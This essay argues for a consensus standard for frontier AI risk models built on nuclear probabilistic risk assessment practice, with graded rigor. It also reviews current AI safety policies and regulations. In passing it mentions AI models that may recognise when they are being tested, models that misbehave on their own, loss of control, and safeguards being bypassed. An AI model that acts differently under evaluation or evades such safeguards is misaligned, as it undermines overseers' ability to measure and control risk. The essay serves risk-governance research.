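# Designing a Consensus Standard for Frontier AI Risk Models, with Grades of Rigor Taken from Nuclear Practice

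## What a nuclear risk-model standard does and what frontier AI lacks

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for identifying what can go wrong in a complex system and estimating numerically how likely it is and how bad it would be. The method matured in nuclear power, where serious accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. In the United States, each plant's owner builds a PRA for the plant. A consensus standard, which a balanced committee of interested parties approves after public review, sets out what the PRA must contain at each grade of rigor.

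Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also have to judge rare and severe harms, such as an AI model helping criminals break into a hospital's network. They have no common standard for doing so. Each company picks its own evidence and decides when it has enough, so an outsider comparing two companies' conclusions cannot tell whether they differ because of the AI models or because of the quality of the analysis. A standard like the nuclear one would govern the risk model, which is the set of scenarios, estimates and calculations that links an AI model to expected harm.

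### Three questions and a small event tree

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces the three questions to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has used them ever since. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) writes risk as R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c, where Sᵢ is a scenario, Lᵢ is its likelihood, Xᵢ is its consequences, and the subscript c means that the set is complete, or at least includes every scenario that matters. Many people instead multiply each scenario's likelihood by its consequences and add up the results. The sum is easy to compare with a numerical limit, but it doesn't show whether the risk comes from many small accidents or one rare disaster.

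Analysts often lay out the scenarios as event trees. A tree starts from an initiating event, which is a disturbance to normal operation, and branches wherever a protection either works or fails. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year on average, an example figure from Siu and colleagues. The plant then depends on its diesel generators and, if those fail, on a crew restoring power before the reactor core overheats. Suppose also that the generators have a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the crew has a 1 in 10 chance of being too late (both numbers are made up). The tree has three ends: the generators work, the generators fail but the crew restores power in time, or the generators fail and the crew is too late.

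| Sequence after loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| Generators fail, crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| Generators fail, crew is too late, core damage | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00005 |

The last line works out to one core-damage accident in 20,000 years. The owner can add this frequency to those of other sequences, or recalculate it with a better generator to see how much the new generator would lower it. The figure is not a forecast, and no plant runs for 20,000 years. A real PRA has thousands of sequences. It may stop at core damage (Level 1) or continue to the release of radioactive material (Level 2) or to injuries, deaths and economic loss (Level 3).

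A PRA can reveal what experienced engineers have missed. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants, showed that a break in a small pipe could contribute more to total risk than the large break that designers had treated as the reference accident.

The multiplication in the table is valid only if each probability takes account of what has already happened. A flood that cuts the power line may also disable the generators. For outages of that kind, the 0.01 should be close to 1, which raises the last line about a hundredfold. Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. According to the National Research Council, the PRAs for the two Fukushima plants put core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power, but they left out external events such as tsunamis. They also analyzed each reactor separately and assumed that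 a neighboring unit could supply power, which proved false for three of Daiichi's reactors. Neither gap could be detected from the final number. A requirement about scope might have exposed both, but only if its drafters had thought of tsunamis, and Japan at the time had PRA guidelines for earthquakes but none for tsunamis.

### Owner, standard, peers and regulator

No rule requires owners of existing American nuclear plants to have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but the National Research Council found that every plant had one. Newer licenses do require one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not routinely review these models in detail, but it does when an owner relies on one to justify a license change, such as permission to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer.

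Two professional societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society, have worked on PRA standards since 1998. The owner builds the PRA, and independent peers check it against the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. The NRC accepts this arrangement in its guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). Because the peers have already reviewed the whole model, the NRC's own reviewers can concentrate on the key assumptions and any concerns the peers raised.

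The guide also contains the NRC's endorsement of the standard, which is its statement that meeting the standard, with listed exceptions, is acceptable. Where the NRC's staff object to a requirement, they describe the problem and propose a fix. Following the guide is voluntary. An owner may use another approach that gives the NRC a sufficient basis for its decision, but an owner who follows the guide can expect a narrower review. The NRC also keeps its own simpler risk models of the operating plants and compares them with the owners' PRAs, so it doesn't depend wholly on the owners' accounts.

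The arrangement is slow. The two societies published a new edition of the main standard in May 2022, and in March 2025 the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* still listed endorsement of that edition as planned. A three-year delay does little harm in nuclear power because reactors change slowly, but in frontier AI it would span several generations of models.

### Requirements for what, not how

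The nuclear standard defines what a sound PRA must contain and leaves the method open. ASME (2013) draws this distinction between "what" and "how" in its training material for users of the standard. For example, an owner may have to estimate how often operators fail at a task in an emergency, but can choose among several techniques for doing so. A better technique therefore does not make the standard obsolete, but two competent teams can meet the same requirement and arrive at different numbers. The NRC addresses part of this problem by endorsing separate peer-review requirements for newly developed methods.

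The case for leaving the method open looks even stronger for AI, because nobody yet knows which method works best. A standard that prescribed one now would probably prescribe the wrong one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews many candidates from other industries, including event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) and structured questioning of experts.

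The requirements form a hierarchy with technical elements at the top, each covering one part of the analysis. The analysis of accidents that begin inside a running plant has eight elements, including initiating events, human reliability, data and quantification. Each element has several high-level requirements, which state in general terms what that part of the risk model must achieve. Human reliability has nine, labelled HLR-HR-A to HLR-HR-I. Under the high-level requirements are supporting requirements, which are specific enough for a reviewer to check. Many of these come in more than one capability category, or grade of rigor. Category I allows conservative or generic estimates, while Category II requires realistic, specific estimates for whatever dominates the risk. The right-hand column below is an invented example of how the same structure might look for AI.

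| Level | Nuclear example | Invented AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Technical element | Human reliability (HR) | Safeguard effectiveness |
| High-level requirement | HLR-HR-G | Credit a safeguard only as far as the evidence supports |
| Supporting requirement | HR-G1 | State what share of harmful requests the filter stops, and identify the test behind the figure |
| Capability category | I or II | I: a pessimistic share taken from similar products; II: a share measured on the product in use |

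In "capability category", "capability" refers to what the risk model can support, not what the AI can do. A developer could carry out a Category II analysis of a weak AI model or a Category I analysis of a very powerful one.

### How frontier developers judge risk now

Current practice is mostly based on capability in the other sense, the AI's own. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine of them as using capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous that an AI model might become able to do. Once tests suggest that a model can do it, the company has to add safeguards, and in most of these policies it must hold back the model if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High for capabilities that could amplify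 existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones.

OpenAI applied the system to its model Astra in the summer of 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. A model can reach that level by finding unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added a computing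 overhead of about 20%. By September 1 OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so.

The threshold worked as a tripwire. A few days of testing led to a pause, and nobody had to agree first on how many attacks Astra might cause. But the August announcement contains no estimate of how large the danger was or how much of it the new controls removed. Without those figures, it is hard to say whether monitoring was worthwhile, or whether half as much would have been enough.

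Some policies come closer to the language of a risk model. In the text that METR quotes, Google DeepMind defines its first threshold for weapons of mass destruction by the additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI, though it attaches no number. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numbers, but these are benchmark scores. A benchmark score is a key risk indicator, a measurement that serves as indirect evidence for a number in the risk model. As Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace the output, because the harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they choose to attack and what lies between an attempt and the damage. In late 2025, they found that public attempts to estimate AI risk went little further than measuring capabilities.

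Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since moved somewhat beyond thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy tied fixed capability levels to required protections, with a commitment to pause if the protections were not ready. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps a table of thresholds but adds Risk Reports, which the company commits to publishing every three to six months. Each must describe the threat models (the specific ways in which an AI model could cause harm), the evidence about the AI models' abilities and behavior, the protections and how well they work, and the risk that remains. These topics are most of what a risk model would cover, but the policy does not require Anthropic to express the remaining risk as a number, and it sets no grade of rigor for the analysis.

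The difference is clearest in how analyses are reviewed. Nuclear peer reviewers check a PRA against a written standard. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain cases. Those reviewers comment on the strength of the reasoning and on where they disagree, but they have to rely on their own idea of good analysis. Anthropic warns that developers may hold very different views of good risk assessment, calls its external reviews an experiment, and suggests that standards bodies and auditors might enforce quality until governments do.

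### The parts an AI standard would need

Comparing the two fields yields a list of technical elements, some with a close nuclear counterpart and some without.

- Scenarios are the causal chains that run from an AI model to a harm. The standard would need rules for finding them and for deciding which ones a developer may leave out, since omission was the failing at Fukushima.
- Uplift is the increase in an attacker's numbers, attempts, success or damage that an AI model causes. It has meaning only against a baseline risk, the risk of the same scenario when nobody uses the AI model.
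- Propensity is how often an AI model behaves in a given harmful way when the opportunity arises. The failure rate of a pump is the nearest nuclear equivalent, but a pump cannot recognize a test, and Anthropic expects that AI models may increasingly be able to.
- Safeguard effectiveness is the share of risk that filters, monitoring, access limits and other protections remove. The diesel generators in the event tree play this part, and the warning about the flood carries over: one trick may defeat two filters at once.
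- Uncertainty needs requirements of its own, because so much of the evidence will be indirect. Some numbers will come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from experts. Others will be bounding estimates, deliberately pessimistic figures that show the true value is no worse.
- Documentation closes every technical element of the nuclear standard as a high-level requirement in its own right. An AI developer would have to satisfy it while keeping some of its evidence secret.
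- Updating follows a slow clock in nuclear power, where most owners refresh their PRAs about every three years. AI models change within months, and so do the attackers' habits and the protections.
- Rules for use would settle which decisions may rest on which grade of analysis, and what else must count. The NRC never decides on a PRA alone. It also considers whether the plant complies with existing regulations, how many independent layers of protection remain, how wide the safety margins are and whether monitoring would reveal a mistake.

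## How capability categories graded rigor in nuclear practice

Owners of nuclear plants use their PRAs for very different purposes. An owner who wants more time to repair a diesel generator needs sound estimates in one part of the model, while an owner who wants to rank every pump and valve by its importance to safety needs them throughout. A single level of rigor would be too expensive for the first purpose or too weak for the second. ASME and the American Nuclear Society therefore wrote many of their requirements in up to three versions, one for each capability category.

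The standard defines three levels for a practical reason, "so that requirements can be developed and presented in a manageable way" (quoted in a 2013 report by EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute). Rigor varies continuously, so any line between two categories is partly a matter of convenience.

### Three criteria and three grades

The NRC names three criteria that separate the categories. Scope and level of detail describe how finely the model represents the plant's design, operation and maintenance. A coarse model treats the backup power supply as one unit, while a fine one includes each generator's fuel pump and starting battery. The use of plant-specific information is the extent to which the model's numbers come from the plant itself, such as a generator's own test record, rather than from industry averages. Realism is how closely the model reflects the plant's probable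 response, rather than deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The 2009 edition of the standard applied the criteria roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and level of detail | Enough to compare whole systems, or parallel trains of equipment within a system | Enough to compare the significant contributors, down to single components where necessary | Enough to compare all contributors at the level of components |
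| Plant-specific information | Generic data, with allowance for unusual features of the plant | Plant-specific data for the significant contributors | Plant-specific data for all contributors, where they exist |
| Realism | Departures from realism have a moderate effect on the conclusions | Departures have a small effect | Departures have a negligible effect |

Much of the difference between the columns depends on the word "significant", which reviewers could not apply without a number. The NRC's draft guide *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2006) defines it numerically. An analyst ranks the accident sequences by their contribution to core-damage frequency and counts as significant the top sequences that together make up 95% of the total, plus any that contribute more than about 1% alone.

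A single event, such as a pump failure or an operator's error, is significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk-achievement worth is above 2. The first criterion means roughly that more than 0.5% of the total risk comes from accident scenarios that include the event. The second means that the total risk would more than double if the event were certain to happen. The second criterion identifies equipment that rarely fails but whose failure would greatly increase the risk.

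### One requirement at three grades

Supporting requirement HR-G1 deals with the probability that operators fail at a task once an accident has begun. In the 2009 edition, Category I allowed conservative estimates such as screening values, which are rough, deliberately high first estimates. Category II required a detailed analysis of each significant error and allowed screening values for the rest. Category III required a detailed analysis of every error.

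A detailed analysis covers factors such as how much time the crew has, what the instruments show and how well the crew has practised the task. In April 2005 the NRC published good practices for this work that closely parallel the requirements of the 2002 standard. It later compared the common techniques against those practices, which helps analysts choose one.

This example uses made-up numbers to show what each grade adds. As before, a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year and its generators then fail 1 time in 100, so the crew has to restore power 500 times per million years of operation. A screening value for the crew's chance of being too late might be 0.5, and a detailed analysis might lower the estimate to 0.1. Operators must also open a certain valve by hand twice per million years, and their chance of failing has a screening value of 0.1 and a detailed estimate of 0.01. All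 other sequences add 50 core-damage accidents per million years.

| Core-damage accidents per million reactor-years (made-up figures) | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew too late to restore power | 500 × 0.5 = 250 | 500 × 0.1 = 50 | 500 × 0.1 = 50 |
| Operators fail to open the valve | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| All other sequences | 50 | 50 | 50 |
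| Total | 300.2 | 100.2 | 100.02 |

With the Category II figures, the crew's error accounts for half of the total risk, and the total would be about five and a half times as high if the crew always failed. The valve error accounts for 0.2%, and the total would rise by only about 2% if that error always occurred. Category II therefore requires a study of the crew's error but not of the valve error. That study cuts the risk estimate by two thirds. Category III also requires a study of the valve error, which changes the total by less than 0.2%. A real PRA contains many minor actions like the valve one, and each would need its own study under Category III.

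The table also shows a weakness of pessimistic figures. In the Category I column, the crew's error makes up 83% of the risk, so an owner who trusted that column would give too little attention to the other sequences. The NRC warns that conservative assumptions can bias rankings of what contributes most to risk, and expects analysts to assess this effect separately for each group of hazards, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, before they combine the results.

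Pessimistic assumptions that inflate a risk estimate also inflate the estimated benefit of reducing that risk. If the owner buys generators that fail half as often, the estimated benefit is 125 fewer accidents per million years in the Category I model and 25 fewer in the Category II model. A Category I estimate can therefore support the claim that a risk is below some limit, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a safety measure is worth its price.

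### How the intended use decides the grade

Capability categories apply to individual supporting requirements rather than to a whole PRA, so a model may meet HR-G1 at Category II and a requirement about failure data at Category I. The high-level requirements above the supporting requirements have no grades, and a sound model always has to meet them.

A requirement may apply to hundreds of pumps and valves, so peer reviewers need a rule for the occasional lapse. Under the NRC's rule, an owner who has defined the boundaries of nearly every component but overlooked a few still meets the requirement, while an owner who has defined none does not. Both must correct the lapses or show that they do not matter for the decision, and document what they did.

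The choice of grade follows from that decision. NRC staff expect Category II, which they equate with current good practice, to be acceptable for most applications. They say Category I may be acceptable for some requirements in some applications, but this does not give general approval to a model built at Category I throughout.

The NRC also warns against assuming that good practice is enough for every decision. Its example is pipe failures, which analysts do not normally include in a plant's basic PRA. An owner who wants to change how pipes are inspected needs a model that includes these failures. Adding them to the existing model takes much less work than raising the whole model to a higher grade.

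Other decisions need only part of a model, such as the NRC's example of the longer generator outage. If the model omits something the decision needs, such as accidents during shutdown, the owner can cover it with a bounding estimate or ask for a narrower change.

In a 2000 letter from its chairman, Powers, titled *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected that the draft standard allowed supplementary analyses of this kind without indicating how thorough they had to be relative to the categories. The committee expected this gap to create extra work for NRC reviewers.

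Korea later had a related problem. Its regulatory framework resembles the American one, and Korean analysts use the American standard. But Jung, Jin and Kang (2024), in *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022*, found that Korean guidance lacked detail on how to use the standard and interpret peer reviews for a given purpose. A peer review can establish that an analysis meets a requirement at Category I, but someone with authority over the decision has to judge whether Category I is good enough for that decision.

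### From three grades to two

The two societies began work in 1998 and extended the standard one group of hazards at a time. The table below lists the standard's history, from the foreword to ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), alongside the dates of the regulator's guide on acceptable PRAs, from the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

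| Year | Standard | NRC guide |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First edition, for accidents that begin inside a plant at full power | |
| 2003 | Separate standard for external hazards | |
| 2004 | | Guide issued for trial use |
| 2007 | Separate standard for internal fires | First revision |
| 2008 | The three standards become one | |
| 2009 | Revised edition | Second revision |
| 2013 | Revised edition | |
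| 2020 | | Third revision |
| 2022 | New edition without Category III | |
| 2024 | Minor corrections | |

Five trial applications tested the NRC's 2004 guide, and in December 2005 ASME amended the standard in response to those trials, the NRC staff's position and public comments. The NRC then revised its guide in response. Drafters could therefore see, before the text was settled, which requirements reviewers had trouble applying.

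The committee writes in the ASME foreword that it removed Category III because Category II is already meant to include refined and realistic analysis of the elements that matter most for risk. Owners can still do more, but a standard that sets minimum requirements does not need to codify the extra work.

The NRC had probably already made the top grade, Category III, redundant. Its 2020 guide describes a range from the minimum for each requirement up to current good practice (Category II) and gives no use for anything higher. An owner who paid for Category III would have had a better model but, as far as the guide shows, no easier path to a license change.

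As of late 2026, the NRC still endorses the 2009 edition for the existing type of American reactor. It kept that edition in the 2020 revision of the guide, along with an alternative set of earthquake requirements from 2017, and did not endorse the 2013 edition. According to the NRC's list of risk projects, its staff started to review the new edition in fiscal 2023. In 2024, Jung and colleagues expected endorsement soon, but no further revision of the guide seems to have appeared. Anyone who reads a peer review has to check which edition the reviewers used, because the societies' current text has two categories and the endorsed text has three.

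For newer reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, the NRC has so far endorsed a separate 2021 standard only on a trial basis. In August 2026, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) set out a further three-year trial.

### Fewer requirements for fire, more overall

The 2022 edition also rearranged the supporting requirements. Jung and colleagues compared the fire part with its predecessor and found that the number of requirements had fallen from 169 to 139. Among the surviving elements, electrical cable selection had the largest cut, from nine requirements to one, and the phrase "by using a structured and systematic process" replaced many of the specific items. Cable selection matters because a burning cable can disable a pump in another room or start one by mistake.

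The fall from 169 to 139 overstates the simplification. The committee moved the content of ten requirements on fires that follow earthquakes from the fire part to the parts on earthquakes and other hazards. It merged six requirements on numerical screening, which had been a separate element, into another element that grew from ten requirements to fifteen. It also added requirements to identify and document uncertainty in nearly every element of the fire analysis. According to the ASME foreword, the number of supporting requirements in the whole standard rose significantly.

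The committee gathered scattered screening rules into one set that every part of the standard can use. One of those rules lets an analyst drop a contributor that makes up less than 1% of the relevant total, provided that everything dropped adds up to no more than 5%, which a reviewer can check with simple arithmetic. The committee also merged the cable requirements into one that is shorter but vaguer, since a reviewer must now judge what counts as structured and systematic.

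Fire analysts can probably work with the vaguer wording because they have detailed guidance outside the standard and years of peer reviews to draw on. But the standard has never been easy to use without help. ASME's training reference for the 2009 edition is more than 440 pages long and covers only the general requirements, internal events and internal floods. The 2022 edition added an appendix that explains what the standard's verbs mean.

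### What carries over to AI risk models

An AI standard could reasonably start with two grades, since the nuclear committee found no need to codify a third after two decades of use. The Category II rule that reserves detailed work for whatever dominates the risk saves more effort than applying the less demanding Category I to whole risk models. A developer that modelled twenty ways of misusing its AI model might find that three account for nearly all the expected harm, and could focus its testing on those.

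That rule depends on the first-pass estimates being pessimistic. A nuclear analyst can set an operator's chance of failure at 0.5, or even at the maximum of 1, and drop the scenario if it still contributes almost nothing. Some numbers in an AI risk model have no such limit. Nobody knows the largest plausible number of criminals who might try a new kind of attack, so an estimate that looks high may be too low, and analysts would then drop the scenario without the closer study that could have exposed the mistake. A drafting committee would have to ask for evidence that the screening values are high, which can often be assumed under the nuclear standard.

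A second problem arises when totals with different grades are compared. In the example above, the same plant is estimated to have 300 accidents per million years at Category I and 100 at Category II. If two AI developers published totals without grades, the one with the more careful analysis could look three times safer even if their risks were equal. A crude analysis could also make a useful safeguard seem five times better than it is. Each total should therefore be published with the grades of the estimates that contribute most to it, because a single label for the whole risk model would hide those grades.

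Nuclear practice also makes allowances for evidence that does not exist yet. The NRC accepts that a plant still being designed has no operating history, and that its PRA may be less detailed than an operating plant's. NRC guidance for new designs explains which requirements do not apply at that stage or cannot be met as written. An AI model before release is in a similar position, because its developer has test results but no record of public use. If the standard required such records for Category II from the outset, no unreleased model could reach that grade, and developers would have little reason to try.

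The AI drafters should start with specific items that a reviewer can tick off, as the nuclear committee did. A fire analyst who has seen dozens of accepted studies knows what "structured and systematic" means. An AI reviewer has seen few or none, so two reviewers could apply the phrase to the same analysis and disagree completely. The drafters can merge requirements later, once people agree on what good work looks like.

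According to ANS (2024), the only hazards that the nuclear standard explicitly excludes are deliberate security threats such as sabotage and terrorism. This limits how much of the nuclear approach transfers to frontier AI, where much of the concern is about deliberate misuse. Unlike equipment failures, attackers look for the least protected part of a system. If a developer strengthens protection against the dominant kind of attack, attackers may switch to one that the developer had judged minor and covered with a rough estimate. A list of significant scenarios can therefore go out of date as soon as the developer acts on it. An AI standard would have to require developers to rank scenarios again after every major change in safeguards, and to improve the estimate for any scenario that moves up.

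## Which existing AI documents could serve as partial drafts

No document does for frontier AI what the nuclear standard does for reactors, but several cover some of the same topics. A drafting committee would probably start from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two international standards on AI risk, the California law SB 53, and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most call for developers to assess risk, but few give reviewers a way to tell a good assessment from a poor one.

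### Modelling, estimation and acceptance in the EU Code

The Code is a voluntary way for AI companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. The chapter's English text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the developer. Measure 3.3 requires the developer to model the risk, which the glossary explains as specifying the pathways by which it might materialize. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of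 harm. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm, and together these measures cover both parts.

The Code allows an entirely qualitative estimate, which can be a single word such as "moderate" or a pair of words such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. It also allows a range of percentages combined with a range of losses in euros.

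Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by defining tiers of model capability for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer may also add risk estimates to the tiers. It must take its estimates into account and leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards are bypassed, but the decision can still depend on capabilities alone. In that case a poor estimate may not affect the decision, so nobody has much reason to improve it.

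The Code is stricter about testing. Its third appendix requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Developers must also test their safeguards under attack. The more the acceptance decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it, which is the same logic as Category II in the nuclear standard.

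One exemption weakens the scheme by letting a developer skip independent external testing for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must not introduce any materially different risk scenario. But a reference model that was already on the market when the Code came out need not have gone through the Code's assessment. The developer only has to know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

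The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

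### Management guidance from NIST and ISO

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is voluntary and applies to any organization that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organization documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. Under "measure", it chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records the risks it cannot measure. A drafting committee could borrow that last instruction almost unchanged, because it lets reviewers see and question what was left unmeasured. The framework does not set a tolerable level of risk or specify what evidence must support a likelihood estimate.

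NIST's AI center, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025, has produced guidance more relevant to frontier AI. Its guidelines on misuse of powerful AI models, which reached a second public draft in January 2025, cover threat profiles, measurement and safeguards. They emphasize marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. They do not cover models that misbehave on their own. Another draft, from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests, which supply key risk indicators rather than estimates of harm.

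The two international standards both date from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on applying ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. Touzet and colleagues consider ISO 31000 less relevant to advanced AI because it focuses more on risks to an organization than on safety. That objection applies less to ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and societies.

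ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to design its risk assessments so that repeating them gives consistent, valid and comparable results, which a nuclear reviewer would also want. But the clause concerns a company's own process, so two certified companies can use different scales and evidence. The certificate shows that a company assesses risk in an orderly way, but not that any particular estimate is sound.

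### Disclosure under California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The part quoted by METR requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses the thresholds. Under the law, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A committee could use those figures to decide which scenarios belong in a risk model, but the law attaches no probability to them.

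*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats this flexibility as deliberate. Acting too early could entrench policies that don't work, while waiting could leave society exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, so that later policy can draw on that evidence. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require in frameworks.

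The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law falls short on the "verify" part of "trust but verify". It provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of the bill gave the attorney general power to make rules, while the final version has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Nobody in California therefore has quite the NRC's power to endorse a standard without a new law.

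California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but it has not given auditors a technical text to audit against. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers, with approval criteria due by May 1, 2027, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and Moses finds that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would go further, with state baseline standards and compulsory independent testing throughout development and use, but they were not law as of early December 2026.

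New York and Illinois have also passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A consensus standard could have some effect in California even without new legislation. SB 53 already requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Under the EU Code, companies may also be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions.

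### Tests of capability in the industry reports

The most practical material on evidence comes from the developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways its members judge whether an AI model is dangerous. A relative assessment compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes an obstacle that experts consider decisive, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. In a threat simulation, testers compare how often people succeed at a large part of a simulated attack with and without the model.

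Developers can start with the relative assessment and move on to the others if it cannot rule out danger. This progression is the closest thing in the documents to capability categories, because it requires stronger evidence as the AI model becomes more capable. A drafting committee could turn it into grades by stating which conclusions each kind of test can support. The committee would also have to address the fact that a relative assessment repeats any mistake in the original judgment that the older model was safe.

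The Forum describes the report as a snapshot of current practice rather than a standard, and accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions may be equally valid. The report does not cover the effectiveness of new safeguards, the alignment of AI models or monitoring after release. It lists the benchmarks in common use at the time, such as SWE-bench for software tasks, but the Forum expects developers to replace them as models improve, so a standard that copied the list would soon be out of date.

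A shorter brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, recommends testing both the whole product and the underlying model, and varying the wording of test prompts because small changes can affect the results. It also advises evaluators to "consider" measuring marginal risk, for instance by comparing an AI model with a web search. A reviewer could hardly fail a developer under that wording, because a developer that considered the comparison and rejected it would have followed the advice. The brief acknowledges that there is little scientific consensus on how best to evaluate particular safety concerns.

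### Coverage of the parts a standard needs

The table below rates each document on the eight parts an AI standard would need. "Checkable" means two reviewers with the same file would probably agree on whether the developer had done enough. "General" means the document raises the subject but leaves the developer to decide what is enough. The ratings involve some judgment, especially where a document covers a subject only in passing.

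| Document | Scenarios | Uplift | Propensity | Safeguards | Uncertainty | Documentation | Updating | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | General | General | General | General | General | Checkable | Checkable | General |
| NIST framework and misuse draft | General | General | General | General | General | General | General | General |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | General | Absent | Absent | General | General | General | General | General |
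| ISO/IEC 42001 | General | Absent | Absent | General | Absent | Checkable | General | Absent |
| SB 53 | Absent | Absent | General | General | Absent | Checkable | Checkable | Absent |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | General | General | Absent | General | General | General | General | General |

Only five of the 48 cells are checkable, and all five concern documentation or updating. Under the EU Code, for example, a developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also update its report on a leading model at least every six months, with a few exceptions. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the developer's framework. A reviewer can verify these requirements without knowing much about risk.

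Some of the Code's "general" cells are nearly checkable. Developers' reports must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the AI model's full abilities. That comparison could yield a number for safeguard effectiveness, but the Code allows developers to describe it in words. Reports must also compare test scores with human baselines where applicable. Those baselines compare the AI model with people, but uplift is the difference between how people perform with the AI model and without it.

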